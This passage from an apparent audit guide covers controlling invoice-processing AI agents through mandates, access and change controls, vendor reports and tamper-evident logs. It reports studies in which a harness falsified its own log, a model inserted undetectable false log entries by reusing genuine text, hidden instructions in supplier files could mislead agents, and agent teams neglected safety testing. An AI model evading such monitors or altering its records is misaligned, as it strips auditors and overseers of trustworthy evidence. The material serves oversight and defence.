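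Proposals for what a mandate should contain overlap a good deal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes stating the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority and the conditions for handing a case to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds instructions for retiring the agent. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes software that would check every action against a digitally signed mandate. This mandate names the principal, the agent and its version, the permitted tools, the limits and the period of validity. The software is unfinished and has no test results, but auditors can already use its list of fields.

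The invented company's full mandate reads as follows.

| Term | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, who signed the mandate and can withdraw it |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, create records, match them to orders and deliveries, approve and post |
| Amount | 5,000 euros or less per invoice, before tax |
| Match | Within 2% of the order's total and of the value delivered, before tax |
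| Supplier | On the supplier list, with bank details unchanged since the last payment |
| Data | Invoice mailbox, orders, delivery records and supplier list |
| Passing to a person | Any invoice that fails a condition or that the agent can't match. An employee must approve or reject it under their own account before payment |
| Version and dates | Mandate version 1, in force 1 January to 31 December |
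| Agent versions covered | Version 1 from 1 January, version 2 from 12 May, version 3 from 21 September |

The exact wording of an agent's permissions matters. An invoice for 4,500 euros plus 20% tax comes to 5,400, so without "before tax" the company and its auditor could disagree about whether the agent may approve it. "Unchanged" is also unclear without a starting date.

The mandate leaves out the choice of ledger account and sets no limit on the total amount approved. At up to 5,000 euros each, 96,000 approvals could total 480 million euros. Racioppi's design allows for cumulative limits. A monthly limit per supplier would help if an employee split a 9,000-euro purchase into two orders of 4,500 euros.

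The proposals differ on how to handle unclear cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* would send a doubtful action to a responsible person instead of refusing it automatically. Racioppi's software would refuse anything the mandate doesn't permit, and ask a person only where the mandate requires confirmation. Refusal is safer for a bank transfer but isn't enough for an invoice. The company may still owe the money, and if nobody looks at the refused invoice, the debt may never reach the accounts.

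### Terms that a record can settle

The auditor can check the 5,000-euro limit against the invoice and the bank-details condition against the history of the supplier list, but has no record against which to check a term such as "reasonable price" or "nothing unusual". Racioppi concedes that checkable constraints limit an agent's authority, not its judgment, so an action can satisfy every term and still be a bad idea. For example, an invoice for helmets at 20 euros each would pass even if other suppliers sold them for 12.

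A company can replace some vague terms with testable ones. For example, "reasonable price" might become "no more than 5% above the contract price". The new term is narrower, since it won't catch a contract price that was too high to begin with. If the company keeps the broader term, it should name the person who decides whether a price is reasonable, so that a record can at least show that this person made the decision.

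Matching is only partly checkable. Anyone can recalculate the 2%, but someone has to decide that "hard hats, white" are the safety helmets on the order. The company could make the whole condition checkable by requiring identical item numbers, but it would then send many more invoices to people.

### Turning a claim into something an auditor can check

Companies tend to describe their controls in sentences such as "a person approves every large payment". According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

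- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the required records, which the auditor can obtain from named writers
- the decision rule

Zhao adapted this from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. Under that standard, practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept an engagement. A record's value depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

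The company's sentence is ambiguous. "Large" presumably means above 5,000 euros, but a "payment" could be an invoice or a bank transfer. The agent could approve three invoices of 2,000 euros from one supplier, and the company could pay them in a single transfer of 6,000. "Approves" could even refer to the treasury employee releasing each week's payments, in which case the claim would be true of every payment and mean very little. Zhao's worksheet requires the company to specify which meanings it intends.

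| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person approves every large payment." |
| Policy and version | Mandate version 1: an employee must approve each invoice above 5,000 euros before tax, under their own account and before payment. Releasing the weekly payments doesn't count |
| Actions and period | All such invoices that the company paid from 1 January to 31 December |
| Records and writers | List of transfers (the bank); invoices settled by each transfer, and approvals (the accounting system, run by IT); original invoices (the mail archive, run by IT); agent log (the harness, the software that runs the agent) |
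| Decision rule | Trace each transfer to its invoices, and each invoice above the limit to an employee's earlier approval of the same amount and bank account. One proven exception defeats the claim, and a missing record can leave it undecided |
| Out of reach | Whether the employee read or understood the invoice |

The auditor starts from the bank's list because the employees' queue holds only the invoices that the agent passed on. If the agent wrongly approved an invoice for 7,000 euros, the invoice would be missing from the queue, but the payment would still be on the bank's list.

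Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the company before looking at any records. Otherwise a manager who learns of an exception may decide that the weekly release counted after all. Nobody has tested the method in practice, and it leaves out materiality and sampling. It is also stricter than an ordinary test of controls. A single exception disproves a claim about "every" payment, whereas an auditor may still rely on a control that failed once.

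### When the mandate is missing or doesn't match

Some agents, such as the analyst's script, will have no written mandate. The auditor shouldn't write one and then test the agent against it, because that would mean auditing their own rule. Management can write one, but the auditor can test the agent against it only from the date of approval. For the earlier months, the auditor can look for evidence of what someone had authorized at the time, such as an email in which the head of purchasing agreed to the script and its limits. If the auditor finds none, the control's design is probably deficient, even if there are few errors in the sample tested. The auditor would then check the bank changes directly with suppliers, or against records that the script can't alter.

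Management may also want to approve actions retroactively. Racioppi's design allows this if the approval is a new record and the original log stays unchanged. Such an approval can show that the company now accepts a payment, but not that a control worked when the payment was made.

In other cases the company has a mandate, but the agent's instructions or permissions differ from it. The mandate should prevail, because someone with authority approved it. Suppose the mandate lets the agent approve invoices up to 5,000 euros, but the prompt allows up to 7,500. Every approval between those amounts is a breach of the mandate, even though the agent followed the prompt. The auditor has to find out who changed the prompt and when, and search for approvals in that range. If the prompt instead sets the maximum at 4,000 euros, there is no breach, but the difference suggests that nobody compares the two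 documents.

An agent's permissions can also be wider than its mandate. If the mandate covers invoices up to 5,000 euros but the agent's account can approve up to 50,000, the lower limit holds only as long as the model follows its prompt. That is a weak design even in a year without a breach. But as Zhao points out about an agent that could email any address, a configuration doesn't show what the agent actually did.

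The auditor should compare the mandate, the prompt and the permissions for each of the three versions of the invoice agent, since a match in January doesn't show that they still matched after the changes in May and September.

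## Testing access, changes and segregation of duties

The mandate, prompt and permissions stay matched only as long as the company controls who can change them through its general IT controls. BDO thinks the four existing categories of these controls (user access, program changes, computer operations and program development) are enough for AI, but they have to cover more components, such as the model, the agent, the data feeds and the orchestration software that routes work between them. BDO also says the controls become significantly more important when a company relies on the AI, as the invented company does for its 96,000 invoices.

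### Access

The auditor first needs to know what the agent could do, even if it never did it. They obtain the permissions of the agent's account from the accounting system and compare them with the actions the mandate permits. For example, the account might be able to create, match, approve and post invoices, as the mandate allows, but also to edit the supplier list, because IT copied a senior clerk's role to save time. The agent could then get around the mandate's condition about bank details.

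Permission lists are often hard to interpret, so the auditor should also have someone try a forbidden action. For example, if the agent may approve invoices up to 5,000 euros, an IT employee can use its credentials in a test copy of the accounting system to try to approve one for 5,001 euros while the auditor watches. If the system refuses, the limit doesn't depend on the model, but if the approval goes through, only the prompt enforces the limit.

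Sometimes an agent's account has wide permissions, but the harness running the agent gives it only a few tools. The auditor can rely partly on this restriction if it is in the harness's code and few people can change that code. The restriction is much weaker if the agent can also write and run its own programs, because the agent might then find the account's key and call the accounting system directly.

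| How the agent connects | Test | Evidence | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the accounting system | Run the feature for a user with few rights and see if it exceeds them | Settings, vendor's documentation, result of the trial | It runs under a general system account with wide rights |
| Through employees' screens | Compare its role with the mandate and find out who knows the password | Role settings, sign-in records | It has a clerk's full role, or uses the clerk's own account |
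| Through a programming interface | List what the key permits and try something the mandate forbids | Key's permissions, issue date and users | The key permits everything and never expires |

BDO also asks whether the company's regular user access reviews deal with agents properly. A review that starts from the personnel department's staff list will miss the agents. If the review does include an agent's account, the auditor should ask whether the reviewer compared its permissions with the agent's mandate or only confirmed that the account was still in use. Periodic reviews also miss short-lived permissions, so the auditor needs the full history of the role. If IT raised the agent's limit to 50,000 euros on 3 March to clear a backlog and lowered it again on 20 March, a review on 31 March would find nothing wrong.

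The auditor also needs a list of the people who can edit the prompt, because they can in effect approve invoices. None of them should be able to add suppliers or release payments.

### Changes

Change controls for an agent need to cover much more than program code. COSO wants companies to have a version history, an approval process and a rollback plan for prompts, data connectors and similar settings.

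| Item | Example of a change | Evidence | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version reads poor scans differently | Exact version name in the settings and the agent log | The settings give only a general name, so the vendor can switch versions |
| Instructions | "Within 2%" becomes "about 2%" | Dated copies of the full text and the approver's name | Someone edits the live prompt to fix an urgent problem |
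| Tools | The agent gains a tool that updates supplier records | List of tools for each version | IT treats the new tool as a separate project |
| Thresholds | The tolerance rises from 2% to 3% | History of the setting and tests of the new value | Several small increases, all approved but none tested |
| Reference data | Finance replaces the table of ledger accounts | History of the table | Finance edits it outside the change process |

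Orders and supplier records change every day, too often for any company to send each edit through a change committee, so the auditor relies on controls over who may edit them. The change process applies to tables and policy documents that the agent uses as rules.

In the invented company, the May change rewrote the matching instructions and the September change moved the agent to a newer model. For each change, the auditor looks for a request, test results, and an approval by someone other than the author, all dated before the change went live. This evidence shows only that the company handled its known changes well. To look for unknown ones, the auditor obtains the prompt that was live on, say, 30 June and compares it word for word with the approved text of version 2. If the prompt sits in a text box that keeps no history, the auditor can't establish that there were only two changes, even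 if both are fully documented.

In COSO's example, a reconciliation agent matches two sets of records and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for people. Changing the threshold requires approval by several people, logged evidence and a check of a sample afterwards. The company also monitors the model's behaviour.

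The threshold needs to be validated because a confidence score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of the matches are right. Suppose the company tests the agent on 2,000 items for which staff already know the correct match. With the threshold at 0.90, the agent posts 1,700 items and gets 17 wrong, or 1%. At 0.95, it posts 1,400 and gets 3 wrong, or about 0.2%. The company can use these results to choose a threshold, but they apply only to the model it tested. A new model might give 0.95 to matches that the old one scored at 0.85, so changing the model can loosen the control even if the threshold stays the same. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company automates more and more by lowering the threshold.

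Computer operations need a smaller test. If the agent posts an invoice but loses its connection before recording that it finished, it may try again and post the invoice twice. The auditor can pick a few interruptions from the year, obtain the monitoring records, and check that each invoice waiting at the time reached the ledger exactly once. When this goes wrong, staff have usually restarted the agent without checking where it stopped.

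### Model updates by the vendor

An auditor can't count on the vendor to announce every update. The best source of information about updates is a contract that requires notice, followed by the vendor's release notes and the exact model name recorded in each run. COSO mentions notification duties and independent verification as possible responses to vendor-driven changes. Many vendors offer a dated version, which stays fixed, and a general name that points to whichever version is current. A company that uses the general name can get a new model without changing its own settings.

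The company can also detect an update by running the same few hundred test invoices every week and investigating any change in the results. In another COSO example, a legal team used a tool to extract clauses from contracts. Quarterly monitoring flagged a vendor update that had made the tool worse at reading scanned text, and the team returned to the old version within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, however, the faulty version could have run for almost three months, so an auditor would want to know whether anyone rechecked the contracts it read in that time. Returning to the old version also depends on the vendor still offering it.

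After a model update, the company should retest everything that depends on the model's judgment. For the invoice agent, that means matching, reading scans, passing doubtful invoices to people and ignoring instructions hidden in suppliers' files. The company should also retest each condition of the mandate that the model itself applies, using invoices just inside and just outside its limit. If the accounting system enforces the 5,000-euro limit, that rule doesn't need retesting because a model update doesn't affect it.

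COSO describes testing a new version side by side with the previous one, with sign-off from both the control owner and the reviewers before the new version goes live. The results need to be broken down by type of error. Suppose the old model decides 392 of 400 test invoices correctly and the new one 395. If the new model missed two changed bank accounts and the old one missed none, the company should not deploy the new model yet, despite its higher total.

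If the vendor updated the model on 4 October and the company retested it on 25 October, the agent approved around 5,500 invoices in between using an untested model. A good retest result is some evidence that those approvals were sound, provided nothing else changed, but after a bad one someone has to review the invoices again. The auditor calculates separately how much each change adds to the audit sample.

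### Two agents, one payment

Suppose the purchasing department has an ordering agent in its own system. The agent is allowed to place orders up to 5,000 euros and, for services, to record that the supplier has done the work. The auditor's search of payables accounts would not have found the agent, because it writes nothing to payables.

A supplier emails that the yearly forklift inspection is due, at 4,800 euros, and the ordering agent places the order. Two weeks later the supplier emails that the inspection is complete, and the agent records the service as delivered. The invoice agent finds that the invoice exactly matches the order and the delivery record, and approves it. A treasury employee releases the money with the rest of the week's payments, although nobody has checked that the inspection took place.

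Both agents pass their access reviews. The ordering agent can't approve invoices, and the invoice agent can't place orders or record deliveries. Each system's check on segregation of duties finds no conflict, but together the agents started and approved a payment based only on the supplier's claims.

Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), of the accounting firm PwC, describe a longer chain in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. Agents in four systems close deals, post revenue, buy outside services and update sales commissions. Every access review passes, and nobody flags a problem for nine months, until internal audit finds 87 cases in which the commission was larger than the deal's margin after outside costs. They don't name the company, so the case is best read as an illustration. They recommend assessing segregation of duties along the whole transaction, with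 a shared identifier that links the records in each system. They would also put the orchestration software under access and change controls, as with any system that matters to the accounts.

For the invented company, the auditor would list every invoice the invoice agent approved for which the ordering agent had both placed the order and recorded the delivery. The list might contain 2,300 of the 96,000 invoices, worth 4.1 million euros. The company could fix the design fairly cheaply by having the site manager confirm services, which would return a person with first-hand knowledge to the process.

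### Whether two agents on the same model count as separate

Companies separate duties between people so that fraud usually takes two of them and the second may notice the first one's mistakes. Two agents running on the same model may not provide either benefit. One hidden instruction in a supplier's file could mislead both, and if one misreads a scan, the other may well misread it too. A single administrator who can edit both agents' prompts also controls both duties.

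The closest experimental evidence comes from software development. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models, using the same model for every agent in a team. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times per model and tested the programs on 100 patient records.

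| Model | How much smaller a share of sepsis cases the team's program caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. Teams did worse there too. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A small gap on one task therefore does not guarantee a small gap on another.

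The researchers used another model to read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

The results on review matter most to an auditor. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file.

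The study is good evidence against assuming that a check happened just because the company added an agent to do it. It doesn't prove that a second agent must run on a different model, because it included no mixed teams, and a reviewer on another model might have done just as badly. It also covered no payments, and an invoice agent doesn't usually face two goals it can't both meet.

Separate access and independent checking are best treated as two questions. For access, the agents need separate accounts and separate administrators. For checking, the auditor can give the second agent 50 invoices with planted errors, presented as cleared by the first agent, and count how many of the errors it catches. The second agent should work from the original documents, because otherwise it is only reviewing the first agent's summary. COSO suggests comparing results across independent models or against fixed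 algorithms. Fixed rules are safer where they can do the job, because a hidden instruction can't change a formula.

### Agents that a vendor runs

When a vendor runs the agent, the company's auditor usually can't test the vendor's access and change controls directly and relies instead on another auditor's SOC report. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains that SOC 1 reports examine controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For an agent that processes invoices, the auditor normally wants a type 2 SOC 1 report, which tests how the controls worked over a period, whereas a type 1 report covers only their design on one date.

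Even a clean type 2 report can leave large gaps:

- **The agent.** The report covers the system in its description, and the vendor may have added the agent later or left it out.
- **The rest of the year.** If a vendor ran the invented company's agent and the report ended on 30 September, it would cover only the first ten days of version 3.
- **The model's developer.** A vendor that buys its model from an AI company may exclude that company's controls from the report, and controls over model updates may go with them.
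- **The customer's own controls.** The vendor may assume that customers set the approval limit and remove leavers' access, so the auditor has to test those steps at the company.
- **The invoices.** The report gives no assurance that the agent approved this company's 96,000 invoices correctly.

Bacudo notes that the AICPA's guidance on vendors' use of AI applies to both kinds of report. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an outline of a webcast on the AICPA's updates, lists questions including when AI is relevant to customers' financial reporting, what management's description of the system should cover, whether the audit team is competent, and how the vendor monitors data quality and model reliability. An auditor can ask the same questions when reviewing a report that doesn't mention AI.

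The AICPA has also proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria with points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed. Most reports for 2026 and 2027 will therefore follow the old criteria. These reports can still be useful, because the points of focus revised in 2022 already address segregation of duties in changes, so that nobody approves or tests their own work (Wolf & Company, *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*). The AICPA is separately consulting on the criteria for describing a vendor's system (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

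The AICPA's Peer Review Board is concerned about SOC 2 engagements that ignore a vendor's particular risks and produce identical reports, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a report on an agent contains no test of changes to its model or prompt, it is weak evidence about those changes, even if the auditor's opinion is clean.

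A newer option is a certification from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk is broader than financial reporting, so the certificate shouldn't replace a SOC 1 report unless its scope and tests cover the same controls.

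If no report covers the agent, the auditor can ask the vendor for permission to test the vendor's controls. Failing that, the auditor can test the company's own controls, such as a limit in the accounting system or an employee rematching a sample of invoices. If the company has no such controls, the auditor can't rely on the agent and has to check the invoices directly.

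## Judging whether the logs are sufficient evidence

If the company relies on an agent, the auditor needs evidence of what the agent did with individual invoices. Most of this evidence is in the agent log, a record of the agent's run that the harness normally writes. The auditor has to check whether the entries contain enough to reconstruct an approval, and whether anything outside the log confirms that it is accurate and complete.

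### What a log entry has to contain

The agent approved the invoice for 200 safety helmets in June. A harness could have recorded that approval well or badly.

| Field | Sufficient entry | Deficient entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 54,812 | 54,812 |
| Time | 16 June 2026, 10:42:07 | 16 June 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Versions | Agent version 2, exact model name, mandate version 1 | "Invoice agent" |
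| Source file | Hash of the supplier's PDF and its location in the mail archive | None |
| Invoice | Supplier, invoice number, 4,060 euros before tax | Invoice number |
| Order | Order number, 4,000 euros | None |
| Delivery | Delivery number, 200 helmets worth 4,000 euros | None |
| Difference | 60 euros, or 1.5% | "Within tolerance" |
| Bank details | Account on the invoice and account used for the last payment | "Supplier verified" |
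| Action | Approve and post, with the amount and ledger account sent | "Approve" |
| Response | The accounting system's document number | "Success" |
| Earlier attempts | None | Blank |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. With the hash and the archive location, the auditor can open the file the agent read and check whether the amount in it is 4,060 euros. The auditor can also recalculate the 1.5% from the two amounts. The deficient entry mostly contains conclusions, such as "within tolerance", that the auditor cannot check from the entry.

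*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) judges such records on five dimensions: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Action recoverability has two measures, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required fields that each entry contains. The deficient entry has two of the twelve fields in full. If the log held such an entry for each of the 96,000 approvals, it would score 100% on the first measure and about 17% on the second, so a company that reported only the first score would make its logs look much better than they are.

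Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened before and after the action. For example, the agent might first match the helmets to the wrong order, find a difference of 9%, then try another order and approve. That may be harmless, but an agent that keeps trying orders until one fits weakens the 2% rule, and its final approval looks the same as one from a clean match. If the log contains no retry, the auditor can't tell whether there was none or the harness didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be needed. For the same reason, entering "none" under earlier attempts is better than leaving the field blank.

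A simple proof about policy checkability shows that if no log entry contains a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it holds. For example, if the harness never recorded bank details, the auditor could not test the bank-details condition even with 96,000 entries, and would have to turn to the history of the supplier list. Responsibility attribution, which means tracing an action back to whoever authorized it, usually requires more evidence than the agent log.

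A standard list of fields may not be enough. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on AI agent identity has seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not the values that determine its effect. A log that recorded "approve invoice" with no amount or payee could meet that minimum. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) would also require logs to record rejected approvals and exceptions to policy, so the 24,000 invoices that went to people need entries too.

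Good records don't have to slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks each action beforehand and keeps a tamper-evident record, and found that the software added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Ten such delays per invoice would add up to less than three hours over the year's 120,000 invoices.

### Integrity and completeness

Evidence integrity means nobody changed the entries after the harness wrote them. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection. At the lowest, people with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents them from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains the previous entry's hash. Digital signatures, the highest level, let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

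If someone changes an amount in entry 61,004 from 7,000 euros to 4,900, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 61,005, so the change is visible. A person who controls the whole log can hide the change by recomputing every later hash. Another party should therefore hold a recent hash, known as a checkpoint. An auditor who copies the latest hash in May can use it in November to confirm that nobody has rewritten the entries it covers.

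Verifying the chain of log entries doesn't show that the log is complete, because the harness may not have recorded every event. If the harness never writes an entry for an approval, the next entry links to the previous one and the chain still verifies. Consecutive entry numbers don't reveal the omission either, because the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

Brömme lists similar limits for other mechanisms. A signature shows which key signed a record, but not that the signer had authority. An external timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not exactly when the event happened.

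Brömme proposes measuring completeness by dividing the number of expected events that have a valid record by the total number expected. If the mail archive shows that 120,000 invoices arrived and the agent log covers 119,640 of them, the ratio is 99.7% and someone has to explain the other 360. The expected number has to come from outside the log, because a count of the log's own entries would leave out any missing events and the ratio would always be 100%. Even a true 100% covers only the events that someone thought to expect, so the ratio wouldn't change if the agent also made an unexpected edit to a supplier's address.

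### What an agent log can't prove by itself

Zhao proves that a log without outside support can't show that an agent always followed its policy. Once the company and the auditor have fixed the terms of such a claim, the proof leaves three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

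The proof compares two possible versions of June. In both, the agent log lists the same approvals, all within the mandate. In the first, the agent made no other approvals. In the second, it also approved an invoice for 7,000 euros, which the harness left out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log, however carefully, sees the same entries in both cases and has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

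The same reasoning produces three conditions for support:

- **Coverage.** Evidence must rule out unrecorded violations. The usual way is an independent record, written by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.
- **Authorization.** If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that a person approved this particular action, including details such as the amount and payee. If only the agent's own interface recorded the click, there is a version of June in which nobody clicked.
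- **Completeness apart from integrity.** Signatures and hash chains stay valid in both versions of June, so they can't distinguish between them.

The proof assumes that the team running the agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. The conditions are necessary but don't guarantee support.

Financial auditors might fairly object that they need reasonable assurance, not proof. Testing the harness's code and the controls over changes to it gives an auditor some reason to believe that it logs every approval. But this assurance comes from the tests, and the auditor has to repeat them for each version that logs differently.

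Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a constructed case in which no agent ran. A firm's agent may email documents to outsiders only under a grant, a permission recorded by an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a person must have approved it beforehand. The case covers five states of the evidence, each with a close equivalent in accounts payable.

| Evidence about the emails | Finding | Equivalent with invoices |
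|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't record any emails | The auditor has only the prompt with its 5,000-euro limit |
| Agent log, grant log and mail gateway agree on one email | This email complied, but the claim needs the same for all the others | Agent log, original documents and ledger agree on the helmets |
| The agent's interface logged a confirmation, but the complete grant log has no grant | Contradicted | The agent log lists a clerk's approval of 7,000 euros that is missing from the accounting system's complete history |
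| The agent log names no grant, and the server's records for that hour are lost | Undecidable for this email, with the lost log as a separate finding | An entry names no approver, and IT has lost that week's approval history |
| The signed agent log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email until another record shows who sent it | The log lists three approvals for a supplier, and the ledger has four from the agent's account |

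The earlier access tests can settle the last case. If they showed that only the agent could use its account, the agent gave the fourth approval and the log is incomplete. If a developer also knew the password, the auditor can't tell who approved the invoice.

### What readers notice and what a second record catches

The best measurements of these problems come from software development. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept an append-only log. Language models made these assessments from the source code, and models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The sample excludes products whose source code isn't public, so a company still has to ask its own vendor how its logs are kept.

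The researchers then made one harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also mislead without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A harness for processing invoices with the same flaw would omit the failed attempts that an auditor wants to see.

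In the main experiment, five harnesses ran fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from a public set of software bugs. The harnesses used models from three vendors and produced 364 runs of up to seven minutes each. Three language models and a panel of people then read the logs.

The models were good at explaining what had gone wrong. They identified the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of the runs they read in the first set, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at noticing altered logs. The researchers copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in each copy, then asked readers whether each log was altered.

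| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered logs. Sonnet was no better at noticing large changes than small ones. An auditor therefore learns little about whether an entry is true by reading it closely and finding it plausible.

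The models also overstated the support for their citations. They marked citations as backed by something other than the agent's own words more often than a mechanical check did, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Auditors who use a model to summarize a client's logs should allow for this.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Separate software kept a ledger outside the harness, recording every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. A program then compared the ledger with the log to find items omitted from the log, which appeared only in the ledger, and items added or changed in the log, which appeared only there.

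In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing items in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped them.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions named in advance, it also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one after the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless difference. An auditor's first reconciliation will probably also flag many harmless differences until more exemptions are added, so the audit schedule should include time to check them.

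In another test, a model that knew the rules was asked to add false items that would escape detection. It succeeded 35 times, always by reusing genuine text. A stricter rule that let each ledger item match only once stopped all 50 further attempts. Invoices need the same rule, because one genuine approval should not cover two payments.

A record of messages may not be enough by itself. In another test, the harness gave the model a false result, so the message ledger contained the false result too. The record of programs run exposed it in all 11 runs where it concealed a failure. To audit an invoice agent, an auditor needs records of what the company posted and paid, as well as what the model read and wrote.

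These results may not fully apply to finance. The tasks were short and about coding, a single operator ran the ledger, and most tests relied on that operator being honest. The ledger and the log also contained much of the same text, so a program could compare them almost word for word, but an agent log and a bank statement share only a few fields, such as the amount, date and payee.

### Finding a second record in the business

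A company that runs an invoice agent usually has several records that could serve as the outside ledger.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can confirm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting log | The accounting system, run by IT | Approvals and postings from the agent's account | Invoices the agent ignored |
| Payment gateway's log | The service that sends transfers to the bank | Payee, amount and the account that requested the transfer | Whether the invoice met the mandate |
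| Bank statement | The bank | Money that left the company | Unpaid invoices, and separate invoices within one transfer |
| Copy of model calls | The model's provider | What the harness sent to the model and got back | Whether anything reached the accounts |
| Mail archive | The mail system, run by IT | Which invoices arrived | What happened to them |

A record is independent only if neither the agent nor the team running it can change the record. The posting log is not independent if the agent's developers also administer the accounting system. In that case, the bank statement is safer evidence because nobody at the company can edit the bank's copy.

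The model provider's copies of model calls can also guard against a company rewriting its own ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. They checked only one provider, so the auditor should ask whether the company's provider keeps copies and for how long.

Suppose the auditor compares the agent log with the posting log for part of one morning.

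| Invoice | Agent log (euros) | Posting log (euros) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets | 4,060 | 4,060 | Agree |
| Cable | 2,400 | 2,400 | Agree |
| Paper | 1,250 | None | Only in the agent log |
| Tools | None | 3,800 | Only in the posting log |
| Gloves | 980 | 1,980 | Amounts differ |

Both logs list four invoices, so an auditor who compared only the counts would find nothing wrong.

The auditor traces the invoice from the posting log to the agent log and finds that the harness left the tools out of the agent log. The invoice may still be valid, with a proper order and delivery. But the auditor can't use the agent log to show that the agent stayed within its mandate until the company explains the gap and finds out how many other approvals are missing.

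Working in the other direction, the auditor finds that the paper never reached the ledger. Perhaps the connection failed after the harness recorded the approval. If nobody noticed, the supplier is still unpaid and the company's debts are understated by 1,250 euros.

The gloves appear in both logs, but the agent log records 980 euros and the ledger records 1,980. The supplier's original file shows which amount is right. If the invoice was for 980 euros, the ledger is wrong and the company may have paid 1,000 euros too much.

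A program can do the matching for all 96,000 approvals, and people can investigate whatever it can't match. The auditor should review the results separately for each of the three agent versions, since a new version may log less than the old one. The auditor should also compare the logs with the mail archive, because an invoice that the agent never opened would be missing from both logs.

### Whether written reasoning shows the agent's reasons

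Many agent logs include the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. For the helmet invoice, this reasoning might be "The extra 60 euros is a delivery charge and falls within the 2% tolerance." The auditor can check both statements against the documents. Even if both are true, they may not be why the model approved the invoice.
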